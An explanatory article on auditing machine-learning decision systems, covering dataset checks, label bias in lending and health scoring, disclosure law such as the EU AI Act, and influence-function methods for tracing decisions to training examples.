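# Auditing machine-learning decision systems: what training data can show, what opaque systems hide, and what human oversight adds

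## What does it mean to audit a system that learned its rule from data?

A learned decision system is software that takes its decision rule from examples instead of following a rule that a programmer wrote. Banks use such systems to score loan applications, employers to sort job candidates, and vehicle makers to drive cars. An audit of one of these systems is a structured check of its past or present behaviour against a stated standard, such as a law against discrimination or a requirement that a car stop for pedestrians. Much of financial auditing carries over, but an accountant can ask the person who made an odd entry about it, and an auditor of a learned rule can't do the same because no person chose the individual numbers inside it.

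### How examples become a rule

Take a bank that wants to predict which applicants will fail to repay. It starts from a pre-existing dataset, meaning a fixed collection of examples that existed before the model did: here, the bank's old loans. Each example has inputs (debts, income, years in the current job) and a label, which is the answer that the model learns to predict: here, whether the borrower defaulted. The engineers then choose a form for the model, a formula with adjustable numbers known as parameters. A very small one looks like this:

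s = b + w₁ × (share of income that goes to debts) + w₂ × (years in current job)

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The second line only converts the score s to a number between 0 and 1. The parameters b, w₁ and w₂ start with arbitrary values, so the first predictions are worthless. For each old loan, the training procedure computes the predicted probability and measures the error with a loss function L, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the borrower actually did. This loss is large for a confident wrong prediction and almost zero for a confident right one. The procedure adjusts each parameter in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this until the average hardly falls any further. In symbols, training looks for the θ that minimises (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ), where θ stands for all the parameters and z₁ to zₙ are the n examples.

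Suppose training ends at b = −2, w₁ = 4 and w₂ = −0.5. An applicant who spends half of her income on debts and has held her job for one year gets s = −0.5, which corresponds to a 38% predicted chance of default. If the bank turns down everyone above 30%, it turns her down. People chose the old loans, the label, the inputs, the form of the model, the loss and the 30% cut-off, but nobody chose the weight of 4 on debts, which training calculated. With three parameters, a loan officer can still read the rule directly. The networks that detect pedestrians in camera images can have many millions of parameters, and a single parameter rarely corresponds to a reason a person would give.

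### What an auditor can inspect

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) adopts a definition of auditing in which an auditor follows a structured process to assess whether past or present behaviour is consistent with standards set beforehand. The auditor therefore needs both evidence of how the system behaved and a standard to compare it with. Before anyone can audit whether a lending model is "fair", for example, someone has to say whether fairness means equal refusal rates, equal error rates or something else.

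Auditability is the set of properties of a system and its records that make an audit possible. Verma and colleagues distinguish it from transparency (information about the system is available) and explainability (people can understand how the system reaches its outputs). An auditor with only the bank's logs can compare refusal rates for men and women against a legal limit, even if nobody can explain the model. But even a model simple enough to print on one page is hard to audit if the bank has deleted the applications it scored.

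In 2017 two policy councils of the Association for Computing Machinery included auditability in a list of seven principles. Matthews's *Patterns and Anti-Patterns, Principles and Pitfalls* reports the principle as saying that institutions should record their models, algorithms, data and decisions so that someone can audit them if harm is suspected. An auditor of a learned system therefore has three things to examine: the data, the trained model and the record of use.

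The data are the examples and labels, and any notes on how people collected them. They may contain a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for another. Matthews gives the example of postcode standing in for race, which can let a model reproduce a racial pattern even after its designers have removed the race column. The model is the formula with its fitted parameters. An auditor can run it on new inputs or, with enough access, inspect its internals. The record of use contains the inputs, the outputs, the version of the model in service and what people did with the results.

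Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) propose a much broader record than this in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*. They borrow from English administrative law, in which judges review a public decision as a process that begins before the decision and extends to its effects. Their records would cover the system's commissioning, the choice of training data, testing, individual decisions and any later investigation. They include all this because trouble often starts outside the model, in an organisation's purpose for using it or in a false assumption about where it would work.

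It also matters who conducts the audit. An internal audit team can check code and training data before release, but Verma and colleagues note that companies rarely share the results with outsiders, and that outsiders do not regard such audits as independent.

### Three questions inside "why did it do that?"

The applicant whom the bank turned down may want to know which figures the bank fed into the model, which version ran, what the model produced, and whether a member of staff looked at the result. Only the record of use can show this. Sometimes the input was wrong. Matthews cites E-Verify, a non-AI American system that employers use to confirm that a person may legally work. Between 2006 and 2016, legal workers lost roughly 130,000 jobs because of its errors, many of which occurred because employers gave people no opportunity to challenge or correct the information.

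Or she may want to know what change of input would have changed the outcome. An auditor can answer this question about the model by rerunning it with altered inputs. The invented formula gives 29% if her debts are 40% of her income, and 27% if her debts stay as they are but she has been in the job for two years. The bank lends in both cases. There are usually several correct answers like these, and none of them is *the* reason. The auditor can find them only if the bank kept the exact model and inputs. Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that every system can meet this condition, since computers are deterministic and engineers can make even randomised programs repeatable. He attributes any failure to do so to poor engineering.

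Neither answer explains why the model learned to respond that way, or why w₂ is −0.5 and not −0.1. In the old loans, people with longer service defaulted less often. Perhaps that was only because the bank made those loans in a recession that hit new employees hardest. An auditor can't learn this history from the parameter, and has to go back to the data and the training procedure and ask how the model would have turned out with different examples. Influence functions are a well-known tool for this. They are formulas that estimate the effect of removing one example without retraining the model.

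### Where the opacity comes from, and whether it is inevitable

In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) identifies three sources of opacity in systems such as spam filters and credit scoring. The first is secrecy by companies or states, and the second is a lack of technical skill among people who want to understand the system. The third comes from the characteristics of machine learning and the scale at which the models become useful. A court order can overcome secrecy and a hired expert can make up for missing skill, but an expert with every file still faces the problem of scale. These sources can also occur together. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies because the software was a third party's intellectual property. Even if the owner had disclosed how such a system worked, the applicant might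 not have been able to understand it.

Kroll, a computer scientist, argues that a reviewer can examine a machine-learning system without understanding its mechanism. People decided to build the system and judged it fit for a purpose, relying on requirements, tests and performance targets, however informal. A reviewer can examine these and ask who set the requirements, which alternatives they considered, why they rejected them, and how they know that the system in service does what they required. The reviewer can also measure inputs, outputs and outcomes. Kroll therefore considers it a category error to call the system inscrutable, because doing so directs attention to the workings of a tool and away from the people who chose to use it. He sees the remaining opacity as a matter of power between those who control a system and those it affects.

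In his credit example, a model might learn that well-dressed borrowers repay their loans. The correlation might be strong, but nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy and a borrower could easily game the rule, so a competent validation would reject the model. He also cites a real audit, in which the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a risk score that American officials use in bail decisions, and found that it wrongly rated Black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The disparity arose because the two groups had different arrest rates and the design required a given score to mean the same risk for everybody. This explanation does not depend on the inner workings of the score.

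This is a good argument against the view that nobody can govern such systems, but it is less helpful to someone who wants the reason for one decision. Kroll accepts that learned models are generally hard to understand as mechanisms, that no audit is guaranteed to uncover a system's mechanism, and that design records generally do not reach the people who need them for a review. Often the records do not exist. Verma and colleagues report that developers tend to see documenting data and training as slow and optional, and Cobbe and colleagues use the term "unwitting opacity" for cases in which the builders never thought to record the relevant information. Kroll would call the careless use of learning technology malpractice. That may be a fair judgment of the builder, but the person asking about the decision would still not have the reason for it.

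The clothing example also assumes that the validator has noticed the model's reliance on clothes before she rejects it. That reliance is easy to notice when clothing is a column in a table and much harder when the model's input is a photograph. The fitted parameters determine what the system does, which can differ from what people wanted it to do, as described in the requirements. Kroll's method can expose such a difference when it appears in measured outcomes, but it does not explain how the difference arose.

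### A loan and a car

How much this matters depends on how the system is used. A lending model makes many similar decisions about individual applicants, so an auditor can compare thousands of them. Applicants can also appeal each decision. American credit law requires lenders to notify applicants they turn down, European data protection law gives people rights to see and correct their data, and a bank that finds a mistake can still grant the loan.

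A self-driving car runs on an automated driving system, which is designed to do the whole driving task within stated conditions. Driver assistance, by contrast, steers and brakes while a human driver must supervise. An automated driving system issues commands many times a second, and each command changes what the sensors pick up next, so it can be hard to say which of several hundred small decisions was wrong. Serious crashes are rare and unlike each other, which leaves an auditor few close comparisons. Investigators can reconstruct a lot from the sensor data and software states that the car stored around the time of the crash, but an appeal can't reverse the collision.

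People sometimes conclude that nobody can audit such a system after it has done harm. They may mean that the audit comes too late or that it cannot find the reason for the harm, and evidence for one claim does not support the other. Verma and colleagues raise a version of the first worry when they warn that an audit after deployment can delay remedies while harm spreads. If a self-driving car hits someone, any audit comes too late for that person, but it may still benefit passengers in thousands of other cars running the same software. The second problem arises when investigators have the wreck, the logs and the model but still cannot explain why the software acted as it did. Testing before release addresses the first problem, but it does not explain a crash that happens anyway. Better records and tracing methods may help investigators find the reason, but only in time to help other people.

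European law will require some of the evidence that audits need. Under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, govern their data, write technical documentation and keep logs. These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

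The earlier date applies to lending because Annex III covers creditworthiness assessments. However, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a high-risk system already in service by then generally falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. For most purposes, the Act does not apply directly to a group of products that includes cars. Instead, under the provision on the European Commission's *Article 109* page, regulators must take the high-risk requirements into account when they adopt detailed vehicle rules for AI safety components.

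## What can be found in a dataset before looking at the model?

Before anyone runs the model, an auditor can learn from the bank's old loan files whom the bank lent to, what outcomes it recorded, and which applicants have no recorded outcome. These facts matter because developers risk building any shortcoming of the data into the model, as de Laat (2017) argues in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*.

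### Checking a table of loans

Suppose the bank's table holds 10,000 past applications, 8,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B. The bank approved 70% of applications from group A and 40% from group B. In each group, 90% of borrowers repaid their loans.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Approved | 5,600 | 800 |
| Repaid | 5,040 | 720 |
| Defaulted | 560 | 80 |
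| Turned down, repayment unknown | 2,400 | 1,200 |

The auditor starts by counting who is in the table and who is missing. Group B makes up 20% of the applicants but only 12.5% of the 6,400 people whose repayment the bank knows. A model trained to predict default has 80 examples of default from group B. If B's share of the local population is much higher than 20%, some people never applied, and the table can't show why.

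The auditor next checks what the label records. In a loan dataset, "approved" records a loan officer's decision, while "repaid" records the borrower's behavior and exists only for applicants an officer approved. The auditor also needs the bank's exact definition of default, since a borrower who paid three months late might or might not count as having defaulted.

The auditor then compares the labels across groups. The 30-point gap in approvals does not prove discrimination, because applicants from group B may have had larger debts or asked for larger loans. It is fairer to compare applicants from both groups who have similar finances. Equal repayment rates do not rule out discrimination either, because the 90% is an average over everyone who got a loan. A stricter standard for group B would affect the borderline applicants, whose repayment rates can differ between the groups even when the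 averages match.

The auditor can check whether other columns act as proxies for group by trying to predict group from them. Always guessing A is right for 80% of the rows. If a simple model gets 95% right from postcode, employer and type of account, these columns together carry most of the information about group. Deciding how to handle these proxies is harder. De Laat points out that deleting every correlated column also deletes information that helps to predict repayment, and that it is difficult to separate the discriminatory part of a variable from the rest.

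Duplicates and wrong labels are harder to find. A loan that appears twice counts twice in the average loss, and if one copy ends up in the training data and the other in the test data, the model is tested on a case it was trained on, which can inflate its score. To check labels, the auditor can compare a random sample of rows with the original loan files. Ten wrong labels among 200 rows suggest an error rate of 5%, with a plausible range of about 3% to 9%. A random 200 of the labelled rows would include only about 25 from group B, so it is better to sample each group separately. This method finds clerical errors but not prejudice in the original judgment, as in de Laat's example of university applicants whom biased staff had marked as "unfit".

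Finally, the auditor asks where and when the records were collected. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, observe that people usually lose sight of data once it passes from one organisation to another. A bank that buys records may not know the terms on which they were collected, yet European data protection law allows organisations to use personal data only in ways compatible with the purpose of collection. Records can also be out of date. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, imagine an insurer whose model charges more in certain parts of town. Their auditor confirms the pattern with test applications, then traces it to data from a time when many young drivers lived in those areas and had more accidents.

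### The repayment that nobody observed

The 1,200 rejected applicants from group B leave the largest gap in the table. Let q be the share of them who would have repaid if the bank had lent to them. The repayment rate among all applicants from group B is then

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × q = 0.36 + 0.6q.

Since q can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the rate lies between 36% and 96%. The same calculation for group A gives 0.63 + 0.3q, or 63% to 93%. On this evidence, either group could be the better risk. More records of the same kind would not help, because ten million applications with the same percentages would give the same bounds.

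The auditor needs an assumption or new evidence to narrow the range. If the loan officers had any skill, the applicants they rejected would have repaid no more often than those they approved. In that case q is at most 0.9, and the upper bound for group B falls to 90%. The bank could also find out whether rejected applicants repaid other lenders, or lend to a small random sample of applicants it would normally reject.

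The choice of label determines how much of this history the model repeats. A model that predicts "approved" imitates the old loan officers. If group were its only input, it would give members of A a 70% chance of approval and members of B 40%. If group were removed but postcode kept, it could still reproduce much of the gap. It would also score well in a test, because the test would measure agreement with the same officers.

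A model that predicts "repaid" learns from the 6,400 loans the bank made. With group as its only input, it would predict a 90% chance of repayment for everybody, so the approval gap would not pass directly into its predictions. But it would have learned only from people the officers had picked. If they lent to applicants with irregular incomes only when an interview went well, and nobody recorded the interviews, the model would overestimate repayment among applicants with irregular incomes in general. An engineer might also mark the 3,600 rejected applications as defaults to avoid discarding them. Apparent repayment would then be 63% in group A and 36% in group B, and the model would learn the officers' approval gap as a difference in repayment.

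### The pneumonia model that rated asthma as a good sign

Earlier decisions can also change an outcome rather than remove it as in the bank's case, and this happened in a well-known medical example. A project in the mid-1990s tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what went wrong and reanalyses one of the datasets. That dataset records 46 features for each of 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom (10.86%) died.

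One of the methods in the original project produced rules that people could read. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than others. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without hospital treatment their risk would have been much higher, so relying on a model that had learned the pattern could have led hospitals to send home asthmatics who needed care.

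An auditor could have spotted this before training by comparing death rates for patients with and without asthma. Explaining it would have taken someone who knew the hospitals, because the 46 features cover medical history, examinations, laboratory tests and X-rays, but not intensive care. The label "died" reflected the risk of death under the care patients received, but the project needed the risk before anyone had decided on their care.

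The project's neural networks were its most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, the type of formula in the small lending model. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as riskier than a random survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers still chose logistic regression. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it. They also knew several ways to repair the networks for asthma, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed, for example about pregnant women, who may also receive aggressive treatment.

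Caruana and colleagues later used the same data to train a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature and for some pairs of features. It reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. In its curves, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, possibly for the same reason as asthma. The curve for heart rate had a strange shape, and 91% of the patients turned out to have a recorded rate of 0, a code for "not measured or assumed normal", while no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120.

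A count would have revealed the zeros. The chest-pain pattern was easier to miss, because an auditor has to suspect chest pain before making a table about it. According to a later talk abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers recognised this problem only when they saw the readable model. Inspecting data is therefore better for checking existing suspicions than for raising new ones.

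Whether the asthma pattern is an error depends on how the model is used. In lecture slides, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to predict what happens to patients under the usual care, which is what the label measures.

### The health score that predicted costs

Sometimes the label is accurate but measures the wrong thing. American health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used scores at a large academic hospital. They had the score's inputs, outputs and label, as well as the patients' later health records, a combination outside researchers rarely get. Their main sample was 6,079 Black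 and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015.

The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. The model did not use race as an input. The disparity came from the label, because the developers had trained the model to predict next year's medical costs and the hospital used its predictions as a measure of need. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, and Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that practical barriers to care, discrimination and lower trust in doctors may explain the difference.

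An audit that only compared predictions with the label would have passed this model, which predicted costs correctly for both Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and the two groups had similar costs at every level of the score. The bias appeared when the researchers compared the score with a measure of health that the model had not been trained on. They also simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the difference in health disappeared. This raised the Black share of those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

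To isolate the effect of the label, they trained three new models that differed only in their label on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the remaining third. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% for risk.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
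| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models find expensive and ill patients reasonably well, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles between the first and the last. Only the label changed, which is strong evidence that the label caused the difference. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own data for 3,695,943 patients and found that, at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new label that combined health and costs reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758, with the same inputs and training process.

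### Collections too large to read

The hospital's data had named columns, and experts knew what they meant. Image generators and chatbots, by contrast, learn from billions of items that developers collect from the web, and nobody has looked at most of them. LAION-5B, from the nonprofit LAION, is an index of about 5 billion web images with captions. Developers used parts of it to train popular image generators such as Stable Diffusion. The index contains links to the images, which users have to download from the original sites.

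Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), published by the Stanford Internet Observatory in December 2023, examined child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in the LAION-5B dataset. The method relied on hashes, short codes computed from files that work like fingerprints. An auditor can compare the hashes of images in a dataset with those of known abuse images without looking at the pictures. According to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023), the researchers identified more than 1,000 such images but had checked only a subset of the files, so the dataset probably contained thousands more. Hash matching also can't find images that nobody has catalogued yet. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version in August 2024, but this didn't change the models that developers had already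 trained on the old one.

For a broader search, auditors take a sample. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examined DataComp CommonPool, a follow-up to LAION-5B with 12.8 billion pairs of images and captions. They downloaded a random 0.1% of it, or 12.8 million pairs. Software extracted text from the images, then flagged possible names, addresses and identity numbers in that text and in the captions. Many of the flags were wrong, so the researchers inspected flagged items by hand before counting them.

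Their search for résumés shows how such an estimate is made. Keywords like "curriculum vitae" produced 3,770 hits, and 3,634 of these images could still be downloaded. The researchers discarded everything that was illegible, obviously fake or not a résumé, which left 805. For 168 of these they found a public profile or news item that agreed with the résumé on at least three details, such as employer, city and year of graduation. Multiplying by 1,000 gives an estimate of 168,000 for the whole collection, with a 95% confidence interval of 136,000 to 200,000. They regard the estimate as a lower bound, because keywords miss some résumés and some real people have no public profile. They also found credit cards, passports and birth certificates, and estimated that the collection's automatic face-blurring had missed at least 100 million images of human faces.

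A sample of this size works well for common content but poorly for rare content. If the full collection contains 1,000 images of a given kind, there is a 37% chance that a random 0.1% sample includes none of them. Even with 3,000 such images, about one sample in twenty would contain none. Counting repeats in the sample also badly understates duplication in the full collection, because the chance that both copies of an image are sampled is one in a million. A larger sample would not correct the limitations of the tools. Hong and colleagues' text analysis concentrated on English, for example, and automatic detectors miss personal details that don't follow a standard format.

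Auditors can also lose access to data over time. In April 2025, 21.4% of the links in the sample failed, although all had worked when the curators built the collection in March 2023. Some of the sites had closed and others had blocked the download software. A developer who downloaded the images in 2023 could have trained a model on pictures that the auditors could no longer get.

### What developers have to disclose

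Anyone could inspect these two collections because their creators had published them. Companies often do not reveal what they train on, and lawmakers have begun to require some disclosure. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, which will apply to credit scoring from December 2027, comes closest to the steps of a dataset audit. Providers of high-risk systems must document where their data came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. They must also record how they labelled and cleaned the data, state what they assume the data measure, and look for gaps and for biases that could lead to discrimination. The datasets have to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. A provider that used medical costs as a measure of need would have to write that assumption down, so a reviewer could at least question it.

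The provider records this information in technical documentation, but Article 10 does not require the provider to publish it. Market surveillance authorities can obtain the datasets themselves when they need them for their work.

The Act does require developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training content, using a template the European Commission issued in July 2025. Developers name the large public datasets they used, describe licensed, scraped, user and synthetic data more broadly, and explain how they handled copyright objections and illegal content. They also list the top 10% of scraped domains by amount of content taken, though small companies can list fewer. This list is probably enough for a large newspaper to learn that its site was scraped, but probably not for a person whose résumé was on a small website.

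California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must include, among other things, the sources or owners of the data, the approximate number of data points, when the data were collected, and whether they include personal information or copyrighted, purchased or synthetic material. The statute sets no penalty of its own. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August 2026. Both regimes leave developers considerable room to decide how detailed the summary should be. Neither gives a rejected loan applicant a public account of the bank's data, because an ordinary credit model is neither generative nor general-purpose.

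### Privacy, trade secrets and who gets to look

Publishing the bank's table would expose the finances of 10,000 people, and removing their names might not be enough to protect them. De Laat treats this as one of the main objections to full transparency. Another is that companies could lose their competitive edge. Developers spend a lot of money choosing, licensing and cleaning data, and a rival could copy their methods if they were disclosed in detail. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a similar argument when it sued California in December 2025, claiming that AB 2013 would force it to reveal trade secrets.

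De Laat proposes giving oversight bodies full access and the public much less. This largely answers both objections, provided officials keep what they see confidential. Research access can work in a similar way. In the hospital study, Obermeyer and colleagues could not release the patients' records, so they published their code with a synthetic dataset. Other researchers can use it to follow the method but not to confirm the findings about real people. The manufacturer confirmed the findings on its own data, without making any records public.

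The web collections are a reason not to leave all inspection to officials. Outside researchers were able to discover the problems in LAION-5B and CommonPool because the indexes were open to everyone. Privacy is also a weaker objection to inspection when the personal data are already in circulation, and people had downloaded CommonPool and its smaller subsets over two million times. But openness still carries privacy risks. LAION's creators offered a search tool so that people could find their own pictures and ask for their removal, but strangers could use the same tool to collect information about them. When someone found their own medical records in LAION-5B, one of its creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

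A summary or a confidential file also helps only if it describes the data the developer actually used, and proving that it does is a separate technical problem. Developers have a reason to disclose little, since critics and claimants can use a detailed list against them. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that audits like theirs may indirectly encourage developers to become even less transparent for fear of legal risk.

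## How can one decision be traced to the training examples behind it?

The bank's loan table can show that new employees defaulted more often than others, but not which loans led the model to give one applicant a 38% chance of default. To measure one loan's influence, an auditor could remove it from the training data, retrain the model and compare the applicant's new prediction with the original. If her predicted risk falls from 37.8% to 37.7%, the loan had added 0.1 percentage points. This difference is the loan's leave-one-out effect. Most methods of training data attribution, which score how much each training example contributed to a given output, try to estimate this effect.

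Computing each example's effect directly requires retraining the model without that example. The bank knows how 6,400 loans turned out. If its small model trains in a second, an auditor can do all 6,400 retrainings in under two hours and reuse the retrained models for every other applicant. This is impractical for large models. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) studies language models trained on 365 million web passages. At one retraining a day, leaving out each passage in turn would take a million years.

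### Deriving the influence function

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect from the model that already exists. The derivation in *Under the Influence* (2026) by Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues starts from the average loss that training minimises, and gives one example z a small extra weight ε:

(1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

With ε = 0, the minimum is at θ*, the existing model's parameters. With ε = −1/n, the extra term cancels the example's share of the average, so the example no longer affects the minimum. The task is to calculate how far the minimum moves between these two values of ε.

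At a minimum, the gradient of the whole expression is zero. (A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter.) A slight change in ε upsets this balance, and the parameters move until the loss on all the data pushes back equally hard. In symbols:

H × dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Here ∇L(z, θ*) is the gradient of the loss on the example, and H, the Hessian, is a table that describes how the average loss curves as the parameters move. The auditor cares about some output φ, such as the applicant's score, so the chain rule adds the gradient of that output. Multiplying by −1/n turns the effect of adding weight into the effect of removing the example:

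change in φ without z ≈ (1/n) × ∇φ(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The factor on the right is the gradient, which measures how strongly the example affects the parameters. In the small lending model, it equals the prediction error times the inputs. A borrower with debts at 20% of income and ten years in his job gets a 0.2% predicted chance of default. If he repaid, the error is close to zero and his loan has almost no effect on anyone's prediction. If he defaulted, the error is −0.998 and the gradient is about (−1, −0.2, −10) for b, w₁ and w₂, so his loan strongly affects the weight for years in the job.

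The inverse Hessian in the middle measures how easily the parameters shift. A single loan can move a parameter a long way if few loans bear on it, because the loss is then nearly flat. The loss curves steeply when thousands of loans constrain the parameter, so one more hardly moves it.

The factor on the left measures how much the output depends on each parameter. For the applicant's score s, it consists of her inputs, 1, 0.5 and 1. The auditor could also choose a different output φ, such as w₂, to see which loans did most to set the weight on years in the job at −0.5.

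A positive result means the output rises when the auditor removes the example. If the output is the predicted risk of default, a training loan with a positive score lowered the applicant's predicted risk. If the output is the model's loss on a test case, a positive score means the example helped, because the loss rises without it. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that the 2017 paper that brought influence functions to deep learning reported the effect of giving an example more weight, which has the opposite sign. Many tools also leave out the factor 1/n, which does not affect the ranking but makes the scores n times too large to read as changes in the output.

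### Four numbers worked by hand

The simplest learned model predicts a single number θ. Suppose it learns from 2, 4, 4 and 10 with the loss ½(z − θ)², where z is a training value. The average loss is lowest at the mean, so the model predicts 5. Without the 10, it predicts 10/3, or about 3.33. The true leave-one-out effect of the 10 is therefore about −1.67.

For the influence estimate, the gradient of the loss on the 10 is θ − z = 5 − 10 = −5. The Hessian is 1, because the slope of the loss rises by 1 whenever θ rises by 1. The output is the prediction itself, so its gradient is also 1. With four examples, the formula gives ¼ × 1 × 1 × (−5) = −1.25.

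The two answers differ because the formula approximates a curve with a straight line. Removing the 10 amounts to lowering its weight w from 1 to 0, and the prediction at each weight is (10 + 10w)/(3 + w).

| Weight on the 10 | True prediction | Straight-line estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.5 | 4.29 | 4.38 |
| 0 | 3.33 | 3.75 |

The curve gets steeper as w falls because less data remains to constrain the prediction. The formula uses the curvature of all four examples throughout, although only three remain at the end.

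For a mean, the exact effect is (θ − z)/(n − 1) and the estimate is (θ − z)/n, so the estimate is (n − 1)/n of the exact effect. That is 75% for four numbers and 99.98% for 6,400. Other models curve in more complicated ways, but the estimate improves with more data for the same reason. Each example has a tiny share of the weight in a large dataset, so the straight-line approximation only has to hold over a short distance.

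### Making the formula affordable

The lending model's Hessian is a 3 × 3 matrix. The language models that Sindlinger and colleagues trained have on the order of 100 million parameters, so a full Hessian would have about 10¹⁶ entries, far too many to compute and invert. Even the gradients are hard to handle, because each training example has its own gradient with one entry per parameter.

Engineers therefore compress the gradients with a random projection, which mixes the entries of each gradient into a much shorter list. This roughly preserves the dot product of two gradients (the sum of their entry-by-entry products), and the influence formula is made of dot products. Sindlinger and colleagues also scale the gradients to equal length so that a few examples with huge gradients do not dominate every ranking. The resulting scores run from −1 to 1 and rank the examples, but they no longer estimate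 how far the output would move.

The methods compared differ in what they substitute for the Hessian. Gradient similarity leaves it out and checks whether the training example and the output under study pull the parameters in similar directions. This requires one compressed gradient per example plus the dot products. Leaving out the Hessian wouldn't change the scores in the four-number case, because the Hessian there is 1. It would distort them a lot in the lending model, where years in the job run from 0 to perhaps 40 while the debt share mostly runs from 0 to 1. Loans to people with many years in the job would get large scores just because of the units.

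TrackStar estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients in one pass over the training data, and gives less weight to directions that recur across many gradients. It also gives less weight to whatever the auditor's queries have in common, such as the standard wording of a set of test questions. Its drawbacks are that the gradient statistics only loosely match the actual Hessian and that it ignores interactions between separate blocks of parameters.

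In theory, K-FAC stays closest to the real curvature. It uses a related matrix, the Fisher information, and ignores interactions between layers. Within each layer, it assumes that the incoming values are statistically independent of the error signals sent back during training. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature table would have a trillion entries. The independence assumption reduces this to two tables of a million entries each. A variant called EK-FAC corrects part of the resulting error with another pass over the data.

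Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, trace a sentence the model wrote without using training gradients. They briefly train one copy of the model towards the sentence and another away from it, then rank the training passages by how much the loss on each differs between the copies. This relies on the hypothesis that influence between the sentence and the training passages is roughly mutual. The ranking ignores the sign of the difference, so it does not separate passages that encouraged the sentence from passages that discouraged it.

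Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DATTRI-LLM*, measured the speed of such calculations on four H200s, Nvidia processors for data centres. With a model of half a billion parameters, their software scored 613 training sequences a second by gradient similarity and 375 by K-FAC. With 110 billion parameters, the rates were 6.9 and 5.9. Each sequence had 512 tokens, which are words or parts of words. The 365 million web passages contain 160 billion tokens, so scoring them all once on the same machines would take about 20 months at the slowest rate. This is a rough extrapolation from a test with only 512 sequences, but it shows why auditors of large models use more hardware or take a sample. Sindlinger and colleagues scored samples of about 5 million sentences, so their rankings would miss any influential sentence outside those samples.

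Tracing later decisions can take much less computation than tracing the first. The open-source library Bergson (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) can store the training gradients on disk, so for each later decision the auditor computes one new gradient and compares it with the stored ones.

### Following the training run

The influence formula assumes that training has reached the lowest point of the loss, but engineers often stop training a neural network before then. In the example with four numbers, suppose the prediction starts at 0 and training stops after one step with a step size of 0.4. The slope of the average loss is −5, so the prediction moves to 0.4 × 5 = 2. The 10 contributes half of this movement (0.4 × 10/4 = 1), so with its weight at zero the prediction would be 1. The true effect of removing the 10 is therefore 1 − 2 = −1, but the influence formula at θ = 2 gives (2 −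 10)/4 = −2.

Unrolled differentiation correctly traces a decision to training examples by following the steps that training took. It gives every example a weight and works backwards from the output through each update, adding up how much a change in that weight would have altered the result. It can also distinguish an example used early in training from one used late. However, a long training run passes through far too many intermediate states to store them all.

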